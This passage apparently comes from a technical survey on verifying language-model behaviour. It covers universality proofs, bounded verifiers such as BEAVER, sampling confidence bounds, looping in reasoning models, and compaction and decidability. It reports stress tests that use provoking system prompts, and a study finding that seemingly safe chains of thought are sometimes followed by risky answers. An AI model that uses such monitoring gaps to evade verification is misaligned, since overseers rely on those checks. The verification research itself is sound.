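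A sceptic can say that the universality comes from the software around the model. Cui and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the software that manages the context may run Python programs, so the whole system is universal whatever the transformer does. They therefore want anyone who claims universality to specify this software and limit what it may do.

An earlier proof was open to that criticism. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) showed that Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, connected to an external memory, can simulate a universal Turing machine. The software used regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, to parse the model's output and manage the memory. Schuurmans and colleagues later acknowledged that these parsers did part of the computation. The newer proofs don't use them, and Lewandowski and colleagues stress that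 the proofs need no mechanism beyond decoding and no memory beyond the string.

That answer is a convincing reply to the comparison with Python. The loop only copies, appends and checks for one symbol, while the model chooses the output at each step. If we replaced Llama-4 with a model that always writes "0", the system would no longer be universal.

But the model contributes no more than a table with 1,857 entries would. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that a 4-gram model, which chooses the next word by looking up the previous three in a table, can simulate any Turing machine in the same loop. We could also store Llama-4's answers during the check, delete the model, and run the loop exactly as before using the stored answers. So the proof doesn't identify anything that large language models can do but a simple table can't.

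Lewandowski and colleagues compare the model to a computer's processor, with the string as its memory and the system prompt as its instructions. The comparison also shows the limit of their result, because a processor without memory is a finite device, and so is the model without the string. Universality requires the rules, the loop and the unlimited string together. The weights alone therefore don't determine whether a question about Llama-4 is decidable, and a verifier also has to know what software will do with the model's output.

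### If one rule fails

The induction needs all 1,857 rules. If the model gets one wrong, its string differs from the Lag system's as soon as a run uses that rule. An error in copying a 0 that is followed by a 1 would ruin almost every run within the first pass over the string, but an error in one of the 14 rules that lengthen the tape would affect only runs that need more space when the machine is in the corresponding state.

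After an error, the string may contain two heads or none. A Lag system stops when no rule matches, but a language model always outputs something, so the run would continue with meaningless content.

If the model fails on a rule, the proof no longer holds, but the model may still be universal. A different prompt might correct the error, as happened repeatedly during the search for the final prompt, or a different universal system might have rules that are easier for the model to apply. No comparable finite test could show that no prompt makes the model universal in this loop.

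Almost perfect reliability isn't enough for long runs. On a string of 100 symbols, a single move to the right takes 980,400 steps. If each step had a one-in-a-million chance of error, the model would complete the move without an error only about 38 percent of the time.

### If the output can vary

The check assumes that the same input always gives the same output. Lewandowski and colleagues set the temperature to zero and fix all random seeds (the starting values for random number generators), and they state that this makes the output deterministic. But neither setting prevents the rounding differences that batching can cause.

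*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the greedy output of Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, changed at token 58 in one of four batches. The answers in the Lag check are at most six tokens long, so they have fewer chances to change, but a universal computation calls the model an unlimited number of times.

This matters less when the correct token is much more probable than the alternatives. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities on several types of hardware and found negligible variation for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant variation between 0.2 and 0.8. A model that copies an entry from a table in its prompt may well give the correct token a probability close to 1. The published check records only whether each answer was correct, so it can't confirm this.

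A stronger check, also finite, could measure the gap between the two highest scores for each of the 7,456 tokens. If every gap exceeded the largest difference rounding can cause, the order of addition would not change the answers, and the induction would hold on any server that runs the same weights at the same precision.

Otherwise, the software has to perform the additions in a fixed order. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines' code for doing this produced identical outputs in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B, but processed about 61.5 percent fewer tokens per second. Another project, LLM-42, checks outputs after generating them and redoes those that don't match, so most of the slowdown falls on requests that need reproducible output.

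Without such measures, the theorem applies to an idealised Llama-4 whose answers never change.

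## Verifiers that explore a model's outputs up to a length limit

The check on Llama-4 used greedy decoding, so each of its 1,857 prompts had only one answer. Under sampled decoding with a limit of $L$ tokens, the possible responses to one prompt form a finite tree. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a limit of 32, this tree has more than $10^{165}$ leaves, too many for a verifier to add up the probabilities of all the forbidden responses. Practical verifiers therefore explore the more probable part of the tree and bound the probability of the rest.

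These verifiers need only the network's next-token probabilities. Unlike verifiers for a single forward pass, they don't propagate bounds through the network's layers, so they can handle models with tens of billions of parameters. The problem they address is NP-hard in the worst case, but their running times show how long verification takes on ordinary prompts.

### Following the most probable text first

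*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that bounds the probability that a model's response to one prompt has a certain property. Any deterministic program can serve as the oracle that checks whether a finished response has the property.

BEAVER builds a tree in which every node is a text the model could have generated so far. A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The leaves of the tree form the frontier. At first, the only leaf is the empty text, with a probability of 1. BEAVER then repeats the following steps:

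1. It picks the most probable leaf that it has not resolved yet.
2. If this text is unfinished, BEAVER runs one forward pass and adds a new leaf for every possible next token.
3. If the text is a finished response, the oracle classifies it, which takes no forward pass.

The search ends when no unresolved leaf has a probability above a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$, or when BEAVER has used up its budget of forward passes. At any time, the probability $P$ that the response has the property lies between

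$$P_{\text{low}} = \text{total probability of the leaves that satisfy it}$$

and

$$P_{\text{high}} = 1 - \text{total probability of the leaves that violate it}.$$

The gap between the two bounds is the total probability of the unresolved leaves.

For example, suppose a model has the tokens "a", "b" and "stop", and its outputs are limited to three tokens. The property is that "b" never appears twice in a row, and the tolerance is 0.1.

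| Text selected | Probability | Result | Passes so far | $P_{\text{low}}$ | $P_{\text{high}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | new leaves: "a" 0.7, "b" 0.2, "stop" 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a | 0.7 | new leaves: "a stop" 0.49, "a b" 0.14, "a a" 0.07 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| a stop | 0.49 | satisfies the property | 2 | 0.49 | 1 |
| b | 0.2 | new leaves: "b b" 0.12, "b stop" 0.06, "b a" 0.02 | 3 | 0.49 | 1 |
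| a b | 0.14 | new leaves: "a b b" 0.07, "a b stop" 0.056, "a b a" 0.014 | 4 | 0.49 | 1 |
| b b | 0.12 | new leaves: "b b stop" 0.108, "b b a" 0.006, "b b b" 0.006 | 5 | 0.49 | 1 |
| b b stop | 0.108 | violates the property | 5 | 0.49 | 0.892 |

No unresolved text now has a probability above 0.1, so the search ends after five passes. The true value of $P$ is 0.81, because the model violates the property only if its response starts with "b b" (0.12) or is "a b b" (0.07).

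For this property, BEAVER can classify "b b" and "a b b" as violations as soon as they appear, because later tokens can't undo a repeated "b". This saves one pass and lowers the upper bound to 0.81.

The tolerance limits the probability of each unresolved text, but not their total probability. In the table, each unresolved text has a probability of at most 0.1, but together they have a total probability of 0.402.

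Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no verifier that builds the tree one pass at a time can reach a given tolerance with fewer passes than BEAVER. Any such verifier has to expand every unfinished text with a probability above $\varepsilon$, and BEAVER expands only these, because a text is never more probable than its beginning. However, a verifier that happens to choose a less probable text that ends immediately can sometimes narrow the gap faster than BEAVER.

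### Five models, 300 prompts per task

Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt combined a request from a safety benchmark with a system prompt meant to provoke violations. There were three tasks:

- **Privacy:** the response must not contain any of 3,294 email addresses from a public archive of emails from the company Enron.
- **Insecure code:** the model continues a C or C++ program, and the result must not match a set of rules for detecting insecure code.
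- **Toxicity:** a classifier must not give any part of the response from its beginning a toxicity score of 0.5 or more.

A prompt counted as risky if BEAVER proved that the model violates the property more than 10 percent of the time, and as safe if it proved that the rate is at most 10 percent. For the other prompts, BEAVER proved neither. The following table combines the results for all five models. The sampling verifier in the last row generates complete responses and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones.

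| | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest response, in tokens | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| Tolerance | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Maximum passes per prompt | 500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Average passes per prompt | 19 | 1,139 | 538 |
| Average time per prompt, in seconds | 3.5 | 133 | 123 |
| Prompts left open by BEAVER | 6% | 46% | 21% |
| Prompts left open by the sampling verifier | 6% | 59% | 78% |

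The times are for 32 prompts running at once, so 300 prompts took less than 25 minutes on one GPU, or on two GPUs for the largest model. On the toxicity task, BEAVER spent most of its time on the classifier.

BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as the sampling verifier did on the toxicity task, with 4.4 times fewer passes. On insecure code, it proved 1.2 times as many risky with 1.5 times fewer passes. The sampling verifier is inefficient because repeated responses add nothing and it must generate each new response from the first token.

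Ordinary statistical sampling would be a stronger baseline. For example, on toxicity prompts for Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER needed an average of 595 forward passes per prompt and found that the model violated the property at least 68 percent of the time on average. Ten samples of up to 32 tokens take at most 320 passes. If seven of them are toxic, the 95 percent confidence interval for the violation rate runs from 35 to 93 percent, which is enough to call the prompt risky. Unlike BEAVER's bounds, however, a confidence interval may not contain the true rate.

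Calling a prompt safe when up to 10 percent of responses violate the property is lenient, but a stricter standard would be hard to meet with these settings. To save memory, BEAVER discards improbable tokens and counts their probability as unresolved. On insecure code, the discarded tokens account for 2.4 percent of the probability on average. With that much discarded, BEAVER can't prove a violation rate below 1 percent, even if it resolves everything else.

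Lowering the tolerance helps only slowly. For Qwen3-4B on insecure code, the results were as follows:

| Tolerance | Average passes | Average gap between the bounds | Open prompts out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 0.393 | 176 |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 0.247 | 143 |
| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 0.153 | 99 |

Each tenfold reduction in the tolerance multiplies the number of passes by about five but narrows the gap by less than 40 percent. If both trends continued, an average gap below 0.01 would take more than 100 million passes per prompt.

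The decoding settings matter more. The results above are for sampling at temperature 1. When Wadhwa and colleagues restricted sampling to the 20 most probable tokens, kept only the top 80 percent of the probability and lowered the temperature to 0.7, the average gap fell to 0.011 with 305 passes. Under greedy decoding, 27 passes were enough to leave no gap. But these bounds apply only if the deployed model uses the same settings. On insecure code, BEAVER found 85 risky prompts under greedy decoding and 103 at temperature 1.

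BEAVER's algorithm is deterministic, but two runs with identical settings put between three and six of the 300 prompts in different categories because the server returned slightly different probabilities.

### Why longer responses defeat the bounds

The experiments cover outputs of at most 32 tokens. Wadhwa and colleagues state that enumerating outputs "suffers search space explosion with longer generation lengths" and call longer responses a natural next step.

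The number of forward passes doesn't explode at a fixed tolerance, however. Two different texts of the same length can't both be the beginning of the same response, so the probabilities of all texts of one length add up to at most 1. Fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ of them can therefore have a probability above $\varepsilon$. Since BEAVER expands only such texts, and only up to length $L$, Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that

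$$\text{number of passes} < \frac{L}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this is 32,000 passes for 32 tokens and a million for 1,000 tokens. The number of passes grows at most in proportion to the length limit, but the number of texts that the search leaves unresolved grows much faster.

The following estimate of this effect is a derivation from standard information theory, not a published result about BEAVER. A token with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of information, and the entropy is the average number of bits per token. If a model's entropy is $h$ bits per token, a typical run of $t$ tokens has a probability of about $2^{-ht}$. It therefore falls below the tolerance after about

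$$t = \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{h}$$

tokens. With half a bit per token and a tolerance of 0.001, this happens after 20 tokens.

Half a bit per token is realistic, if anything slightly high for reasoning. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured how many plausible next tokens a model effectively has at each step. On science and mathematics questions, with a temperature of 0.6 and sampling from the top 90 percent of the probability, the average was between 1.23 and 1.35 depending on the model, or 0.30 to 0.43 bits per token. Two models that write long chains of thought had the lowest value. Yang, Li and Holtzman also prove that the logarithm of a long run's probability stays close to the total entropy along that run, which supports the estimate.

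| Entropy per token | Tokens until a typical run falls below 0.001 | Tokens until it falls below one in a million | Probability of a typical run of 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 bits | 33 | 66 | $5 \times 10^{-91}$ |
| 0.43 bits | 23 | 46 | $4 \times 10^{-130}$ |
| 0.50 bits | 20 | 40 | $3 \times 10^{-151}$ |
| 1.00 bits | 10 | 20 | $9 \times 10^{-302}$ |

Suppose we want to verify a model's answer after a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens. With a tolerance of 0.001, the search follows a typical chain for about 20 to 33 tokens and never reaches the answer. Almost all of the probability remains unresolved, so the bounds are correct but almost uninformative, with the lower bound near 0 and the upper bound near 1.

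Lowering the tolerance doesn't solve the problem. At half a bit per token, a tolerance ten times smaller extends the search by only about seven tokens but raises the limit on the number of passes tenfold. Even at 0.30 bits per token, a verifier would have to distinguish about $10^{90}$ typical chains to follow them to the end.

The estimate concerns typical runs, and some questions don't depend on them. If a model usually violates a property within its first ten tokens and later tokens can't undo the violation, BEAVER can prove a high violation rate whatever the length limit. It can also prove a prompt safe if the model nearly always gives the same short answer and stops. The problem doesn't arise under greedy decoding, because the entropy is zero.

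### Markov chains with absorbing states

Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, convert the tree into a Markov chain and verify it with PRISM, an existing program that calculates the probabilities of events in such chains. Each state is a text generated so far. When their method expands a state, it adds a new state for every next token with a probability of at least 0.5 percent.

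Everything else goes to absorbing states, which a run can't leave. Tokens with a probability below 0.5 percent lead to a state called LOW_PROB, as does any text whose total probability falls below 0.0001. Text that breaks the rules of the output format goes to INVALID, and a run that has not ended after 20 tokens goes to TRUNCATED.

PRISM then calculates the probability of finishing with a desired property. This is a lower bound on the true probability, because every run in the chain is a possible run of the model. For the upper bound, Spieker and colleagues add the probabilities of LOW_PROB and TRUNCATED to the lower bound, counting all those runs as having the property.

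Spieker and colleagues applied the method to a small GPT-2 model that plans how to manufacture a part. Each input describes a part by six features, each with a few possible values, so only 7,840 inputs are possible. Eight versions of the model were trained on different shares of these inputs. For each version, they checked every part in its test set. The test sets ranged from 1,176 to 6,586 parts.

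| Share of inputs used for training | Test accuracy with greedy decoding | Average number of states | Bounds on the probability of a complete plan in the right format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.8% | 934 | 0.128 to 0.991 |
| 5% | 96.1% | 55 | 0.629 to 1 |
| 10% | 99.7% | 16 | 0.845 to 1 |
| 30% | 100% | 16 | 0.949 to 1 |
| 70% | 100% | 18 | 0.974 to 1 |

This is a small example of the entropy problem. The least-trained version spreads its probability over many plans, so it has the largest Markov chain and the least informative bounds. The well-trained versions almost always follow one path, so about 16 states are enough.

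Here a question about every possible input is within reach, because there are so few of them and the outputs are short.

In a larger test, Spieker and colleagues used a GPT-2 model with 87 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens, which writes molecules as strings of characters. On average, the chain for a prompt had 13,150 states and took 485 seconds to build and 43 seconds to check. For 110 of 200 prompts, the chain contained no chemically valid molecule. The model might still be able to write one for these prompts, since the discarded runs could include valid molecules. Spieker and colleagues have not yet tested the method on outputs much longer than 20 tokens.

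Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) had earlier built a similar tool for larger language models, LLMCHECKER, which they describe in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*. PCTL is a logic for statements about the probability of future events. At each step, the tool keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches $\alpha$, but never more than $k$ tokens. They call this $\alpha$-$k$-bounded generation. For example, with $\alpha = 0.9$ and next-token probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the tool keeps the first two tokens and sends the remaining 9 percent of the probability to a terminal state.

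They tested it on outputs of two to ten tokens. In one test, they computed a 3.65 percent probability that Mistral-7B would use male rather than female terms in the five tokens after "The player won because". With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $k = 15$, the Markov chain had about 255,000 states. Building it took 23,023 seconds and checking it took another 25,020, or more than 13 hours altogether.

That figure is exact only for the restricted process. If the tool keeps only 80 percent of the probability at each step, it covers $0.8^5$, or about 33 percent, of the total probability of the model's five-token outputs. The model's true probability could therefore be far higher than 3.65 percent. The test with ten tokens used $\alpha = 0.6$, so it may have covered as little as 0.6 percent of the total probability, or even less where the limit of $k$ tokens applied first.

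### What happens to unfinished runs

The three tools treat discarded and unfinished runs differently, which affects what their results mean:

| Tool | Improbable continuations | Runs that reach the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| BEAVER | Widen the gap between the bounds | Count as complete responses |
| Spieker and colleagues' method | Widen the gap between the bounds | Widen the gap between the bounds |
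| LLMCHECKER | End in a terminal state, with no upper bound for the full model | End there, and the tool evaluates the text so far |

Suppose the limit is 32 tokens and a model writes a password at token 40. BEAVER's oracle checks only the first 32 tokens and classifies the response as safe. This is correct if the deployed software also stops the model after 32 tokens, but misleading otherwise. Spieker and colleagues' method would instead treat the run as unresolved, because the continuation is unknown.

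Long responses are a problem for both approaches. A verifier that counts unfinished runs as complete gets a narrower result, which applies only to the shorter text. Counting them as unresolved keeps the result about the full text, but its range may be too wide to use.

### Sampling with a confidence interval

Sampling independent runs gives a statistical guarantee without exploring the tree. If the violation rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no violation in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.001$ and $n = 3{,}000$, this is about 5 percent. So if 3,000 runs contain no violation, we can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent.

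Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method from 1934 that also works when some runs contain violations. It normally gives a lower and an upper limit and divides the 5 percent risk of error between them. With no violations in $n$ runs, the upper limit is

$$1 - 0.025^{1/n},$$

which is 0.12 percent for 3,000 runs.

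The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the length of the responses, the size of the vocabulary or the entropy. The total number of forward passes is therefore proportional to the response length, although each pass takes longer as the text grows.

| Upper limit on the violation rate, with 95% confidence | Runs without a violation | Passes at 32 tokens per run | Passes at 1,000 tokens | Passes at 10,000 tokens |
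|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 96,000 | 3 million | 30 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 96 million | 3 billion | 30 billion |

For a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens, sampling with three million passes gives a useful upper limit on the violation rate, whereas BEAVER's bounds would remain close to 0 and 1. Sampling can be better even for short responses. In the insecure-code test with the lowest tolerance, BEAVER used 6,126 passes per prompt, and its bounds were still 15 percentage points apart on average. The same number of passes is enough to sample 191 responses of 32 tokens. If none of them violates the property, the violation rate is below 1.6 percent with 95 percent confidence.

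BEAVER and sampling can miss different forbidden responses. If BEAVER reaches a tolerance of 0.001 without discarding any tokens, it has certainly found every forbidden response with a probability above 0.001, but thousands with lower probabilities could remain unresolved. Sampling would probably detect these because it measures their total probability, but it could by chance miss a single response that BEAVER would have found.

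The risk of error also adds up over many prompts. Suppose we test 300 prompts, each with a violation rate of 0.1 percent, and pass a prompt if 3,000 runs show no violation. About 15 prompts would pass by chance. To keep the risk of any prompt passing this way below 5 percent, we would need about 8,700 runs per prompt, nearly three times as many.

The main problem for sampling is very rare violations, so Nazeri and colleagues also search the tree for violating responses of up to 128 tokens and add up their exact probabilities. For some prompts, they proved a violation probability above zero but far below one in a billion, where sampling had found no violations with the same number of generated tokens. The search gives only a lower bound on the violation rate, so it can prove that a violation is possible but not that a prompt is safe.

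### From single prompts to many

BEAVER's bounds apply to one prompt at a time. To cover a larger collection of prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues choose 300 at random, count how many BEAVER proves risky, and calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of risky prompts in the whole collection.

On the privacy task, at least 42 percent of the prompts in the collection were risky for every model, with 95 percent confidence. On the toxicity task, the minimum ranged from 14 percent for Qwen3-4B to 90 percent for Gemma-3-12B.

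These numbers are minimums because prompts that BEAVER does not resolve count as not risky. The true share of risky prompts may exceed the upper end of the interval, which bounds only the share that BEAVER can prove risky.

A certificate of this kind also applies only to the collection from which the prompts were sampled, not to outside prompts, however short. Even if BEAVER had proved all 300 sampled prompts safe, up to 1 percent of the privacy collection's 10,000 prompts, or about 100, could still be risky at the same confidence level.

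### Sampling the chain and bounding the answer

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before a short answer. Wadhwa and colleagues generate some chains at random instead of exploring all the possible ones. They append each chain to the prompt and use BEAVER to bound the probabilities of the possible answers, again up to 32 tokens.

They tested two reasoning models with 14 and 30 billion parameters on ten toxicity prompts and ten insecure-code prompts, with 50 chains per prompt. They wanted to know whether a person could judge the answer's safety by reading the chain:

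| Model and task | Chains that seemed safe | Seemingly safe chains followed by a risky answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, toxicity | 103 of 500 | 6 (5.8%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, toxicity | 301 of 500 | 9 (3.0%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, insecure code | 49 of 500 | 11 (22%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, insecure code | 164 of 500 | 80 (49%) |

A chain seemed safe for toxicity if the model decided to refuse, and for code if the draft in the chain passed the security rules. In the code cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the draft stopped just before the insecure line, and the answer then added that line. The high numbers for code therefore don't necessarily mean that the models switched from a safe plan to an unsafe one.

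Entropy also makes these short answers hard to verify. BEAVER could prove the answer safe for only one of the 301 chains in which the 30-billion-parameter model decided to refuse. A model can phrase a refusal in many ways, each with a probability below the tolerance, so BEAVER left most of these answers undecided.

The result for one chain is weak evidence about the others. On nine of the ten code prompts, the 14-billion-parameter model gave risky answers after some chains and safe answers after others. Even if BEAVER proved the answers safe after all 50 chains, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that at most 5.8 percent of the model's possible chains lead to risky answers.

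If each chain has 1,000 tokens, checking 50 of them takes up to 175,000 passes, including at most 2,500 for each answer. That many passes would cover about 170 complete runs, each with a chain and an answer. If none of these runs contained a violation, the violation rate would be below 1.8 percent with the same confidence. Sampling complete runs therefore gives a stronger guarantee about how often violations occur, while BEAVER's bounds show how much the answer can still vary once the chain is known.

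## Reasoning models in use, with token limits and context compaction

Developers of reasoning models limit how much text a model can read and write in one call, which is a single request to the model. The following limits come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation page for that model, and from Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5*, which also lists the company's newer models:

| Model | Context window, in tokens | Longest output, in tokens |
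|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 | 128,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 million | 128,000 |

GPT-6 Astra accepts up to 922,000 tokens of input and produces up to 128,000 tokens of output. These limits add up to exactly 1,050,000 tokens, so a single call always fits in the context window. For verification, such a call is a decoder that keeps its full history and generates at most $T = 128{,}000$ tokens.

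### What the output limit settles

With limits on both input and output, every question about a single call is decidable. Checking one prompt under greedy decoding takes one run, whose output costs at most $6.40 at OpenAI's standard price of $50 per million output tokens.

With sampled decoding, bounding the violation rate for a single prompt at 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 runs, which would cost up to $19,200. Bounding it at 1 in 1,000,000 takes three million runs, which would cost up to $19.2 million. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{4{,}610{,}000}$ prompts of the maximum length.

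The limit also doesn't guarantee an answer, because the chain of thought can use up all 128,000 tokens. "The model never writes the password within $T$ tokens" and "the model finishes its task" are therefore different properties, and a model that only ever writes "a" satisfies only the first.

Computer scientists call "never writes the password" a safety property and "eventually finishes" a liveness property. A finite transcript that contains the password refutes the safety property, but no unfinished transcript can refute the liveness property, because the model might have finished if it had been allowed to continue. With a limit of $T$ tokens, a verifier can decide whether the model finishes within the limit, but a "no" doesn't show that the model would never finish.

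Under greedy decoding, raising the token limit can add safety violations but never remove them, and it can only make the model more likely to finish. This matters in practice because one model can have several limits. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic allows 128,000 output tokens in ordinary calls and 300,000 in batch jobs, though the higher limit is still in beta. A proof of safety for ordinary calls would not cover the last 172,000 tokens allowed in a batch job.

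### Models that repeat themselves

Without a token limit, greedy decoding may never stop. In 2020, Sean Welleck and colleagues proved that this can happen with recurrent language models, even ones that always stop under ordinary sampling.

Reasoning models often get stuck in repetition. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave problems from an American high-school mathematics contest to open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 tokens occurred at least 20 times. At low temperature, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76 percent of its responses, and a version with 32 billion parameters in 37 percent. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 percent, but QwQ-32B, the larger model it had learned to imitate, looped in only 4 percent. Harder problems caused more loops.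 With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51 percent of its responses to the hardest problems and 13 percent to the easiest.

Pipis and colleagues attribute much of this to imperfect learning, which they demonstrated with small transformers trained on walks through a star-shaped network. At each decision, the walks in the training data make progress with probability 0.7 and go back with probability 0.3. If there are five branches and the model can't tell which one is right, it divides the 0.7 among them, giving each 0.14. Going back, at 0.3, is then the most probable choice, so greedy decoding always picks it. If the model had learned the data perfectly, greedy decoding would always make progress.

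A similar failure appeared in real transcripts. On one contest problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating how a two-letter word is formed. QwQ-32B, given the same text up to the start of the final loop, continued without getting stuck.

These rates measure repetition, which may not continue forever. Twenty copies of a 30-token sequence take up only 600 tokens, and a model that reads its full history may still leave the loop later because its input keeps growing. But the longer a repetition lasts, the more confident the model becomes in continuing it, which makes leaving the loop less likely. The rates also come from models much smaller than the current flagships, so they can't be used to estimate how often GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would loop.

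Many developers recommend a higher temperature to prevent loops. In the experiments, raising it eliminated most loops, but the smaller models still wrote much longer responses than QwQ-32B.

### Why sampling stops, and when it may not

Sampling can leave a loop because improbable tokens sometimes come up, including the end token. A blog post, *Where is GPT in the Chomsky Hierarchy?* (2025), gives a short argument that sampling stops with probability one, even with an unlimited context window. The vocabulary is finite, so the numbers that enter the network lie within fixed limits. The network applies a fixed number of continuous operations to them, so the scores also stay within fixed limits, however long the text becomes. Softmax therefore gives the end token a probability of at least some constant $\delta > 0$ at every step. The probability that the model is still writing after $t$ tokens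 is at most

$$(1-\delta)^t,$$

which approaches zero as $t$ grows.

For example, suppose the toy model always gives "a", "b" and "stop" scores of 2, 1 and 0. Greedy decoding writes "a" forever. Under sampling, "stop" has a probability of 0.09 at each step. The model then writes about 11 tokens on average, counting "stop", and the probability that it is still running after 50 tokens is below 1 percent.

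However, the guarantee can be useless in practice. If all scores lie between $-B$ and $B$ and the vocabulary has $k$ tokens, then $\delta$ is at least $e^{-2B}/k$. For $B = 20$ and $k = 100{,}000$, this guarantees only that the average run has at most about $2 \times 10^{22}$ tokens, which would take about 750 million years to generate at a million tokens per second.

The post concludes that these models can't be Turing-complete. This doesn't contradict the universality proofs, because those proofs use greedy decoding, which ignores the end token as long as any other token scores higher. The construction by Pérez and colleagues also uses position values that grow as the text gets longer, whereas the post's argument applies only when those values stay within fixed limits.

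Given $\delta$, a verifier can calculate, to any desired accuracy, the probability that the model ever writes X. It does this by exploring all runs up to a length that a run is very unlikely to exceed. In the toy model, the probability that a run continues past 74 tokens is less than 0.001, so stopping there changes the result by less than that amount. Real models have far too many possible runs to explore.

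Common decoding settings can break the argument or make the guarantee much weaker:

- **Cut-offs.** If the software keeps only the two most probable tokens, the toy model can never write "stop". The same happens if it keeps the fewest tokens that together reach 90 percent, since "a" and "b" make up 91 percent. Welleck and colleagues proposed always keeping the end token among the candidates.
- **Rounding.** The smallest positive number in the 16-bit format FP16 is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. If the end token scores 18 points below the top token, its probability is at most $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$, which rounds to zero. Formats with a wider range allow larger gaps, but any fixed format has a limit.
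- **Low temperature.** Dividing the toy model's scores by 0.2 turns them into 10, 5 and 0. The model still stops with probability one, but on average only after about 22,000 tokens.

### Compaction

A limit on each call doesn't limit a system that makes many calls. Long tasks would eventually fill the context window, so developers use compaction, in which a summary replaces the older part of the text and the model continues from there. With the method that Anthropic's *Compaction* documents, this happens in four steps:

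1. The server detects that the input has passed a threshold, by default 150,000 tokens.
2. The model writes a summary of the conversation so far.
3. The server puts the summary into a special block.
4. The model continues its response from the shortened text. In later calls, the server ignores everything before the block.

According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, developers can also request a summary whenever they choose, and can keep the most recent messages word for word. OpenAI offers compaction too, and its *Compact conversation* shows it with GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI's server compacts a conversation automatically, it returns the result in encrypted form, so a verifier outside the company can't read the state that carries over to the next call.

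Nothing in this procedure limits how many times it can be repeated. The sample code in OpenAI's *Compaction* repeats calls for as long as a variable named "keep_going" is true, so the developer has to provide the stopping rule. In an Anthropic example with a total budget of three million tokens, the software counts the compactions and, after 30 of them at 100,000 tokens each, adds a message asking the model to wrap up. The model could ignore this message and continue, so the software would have to stop making calls to enforce the budget.

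Some systems also store information outside the context. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, can warn a model to save important content to a memory tool before compaction (UK AISI, *Compaction*). Anthropic's *Context engineering* (He, 2026) presents memory, compaction and the removal of old tool results as methods that developers can combine.

Verification depends on which limits apply to the whole run. The following table applies earlier results to such systems. It assumes greedy decoding with repeatable arithmetic, and no new input from users or the internet after the first prompt.

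| What the software limits | Does the system ever write X, from one starting prompt? |
|---|---|
| Each call, with a short summary as the only memory | Decidable, because some summary must eventually repeat |
| Each call, with files that can grow without limit | Undecidable |
| Each call and the total size of the files | Decidable, but a repetition may take far too long to occur |
| Total tokens, but not the programs that the model starts | Undecidable |
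| Total tokens and the running time of every program | Decidable by running the system |

Compaction alone therefore doesn't make verification undecidable. Brösamle and Eckstein's summaries likewise work only within a preset memory limit. The files make verification undecidable if their storage is unlimited. A storage quota restores decidability, but a quota of one gigabyte still allows about $10^{2{,}400{,}000{,}000}$ different contents.

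The fourth row matters for models that can run code. GPT-6 Astra supports a code interpreter and a hosted shell, so it can start programs. A few tokens are enough to write a program that never ends. A limit on total tokens restricts what the model writes, but the program can keep running after the model stops. Deciding whether a program started this way ever writes X is the halting problem.

A time limit applies to both the model and its programs, but the amount of computation it allows depends on the hardware. In one hour, a server that generates 50 tokens per second produces 180,000 tokens, and one that generates 500 per second produces 1.8 million. A safety check that covers only the outputs the slower server can produce in that hour would miss most of those the faster one can produce.

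If the system can read web pages or receive messages, the same prompt can lead to different runs, even under greedy decoding, so the verifier has to consider every possible reply from outside. If the number and length of replies are limited, the question stays decidable, but each reply multiplies the number of cases.

### Systems that have to halt

Rice's theorem rules out a general check for arbitrary programs, so Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that developers should build systems from components with proven properties. They also argue that every system should be built to reach a final state after a limited number of steps.

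The simplest way to guarantee this is a counter that stops the whole system. The model itself could instead contain a value that changes with each step and eventually forces its output into a fixed final state. That state may be a harmless loop, such as writing "Wait" forever, as long as the system can never leave it.

They also suggest making continued operation increasingly unattractive through the utility function

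$$U(t, s) = R(s) - \alpha e^{\beta t},$$

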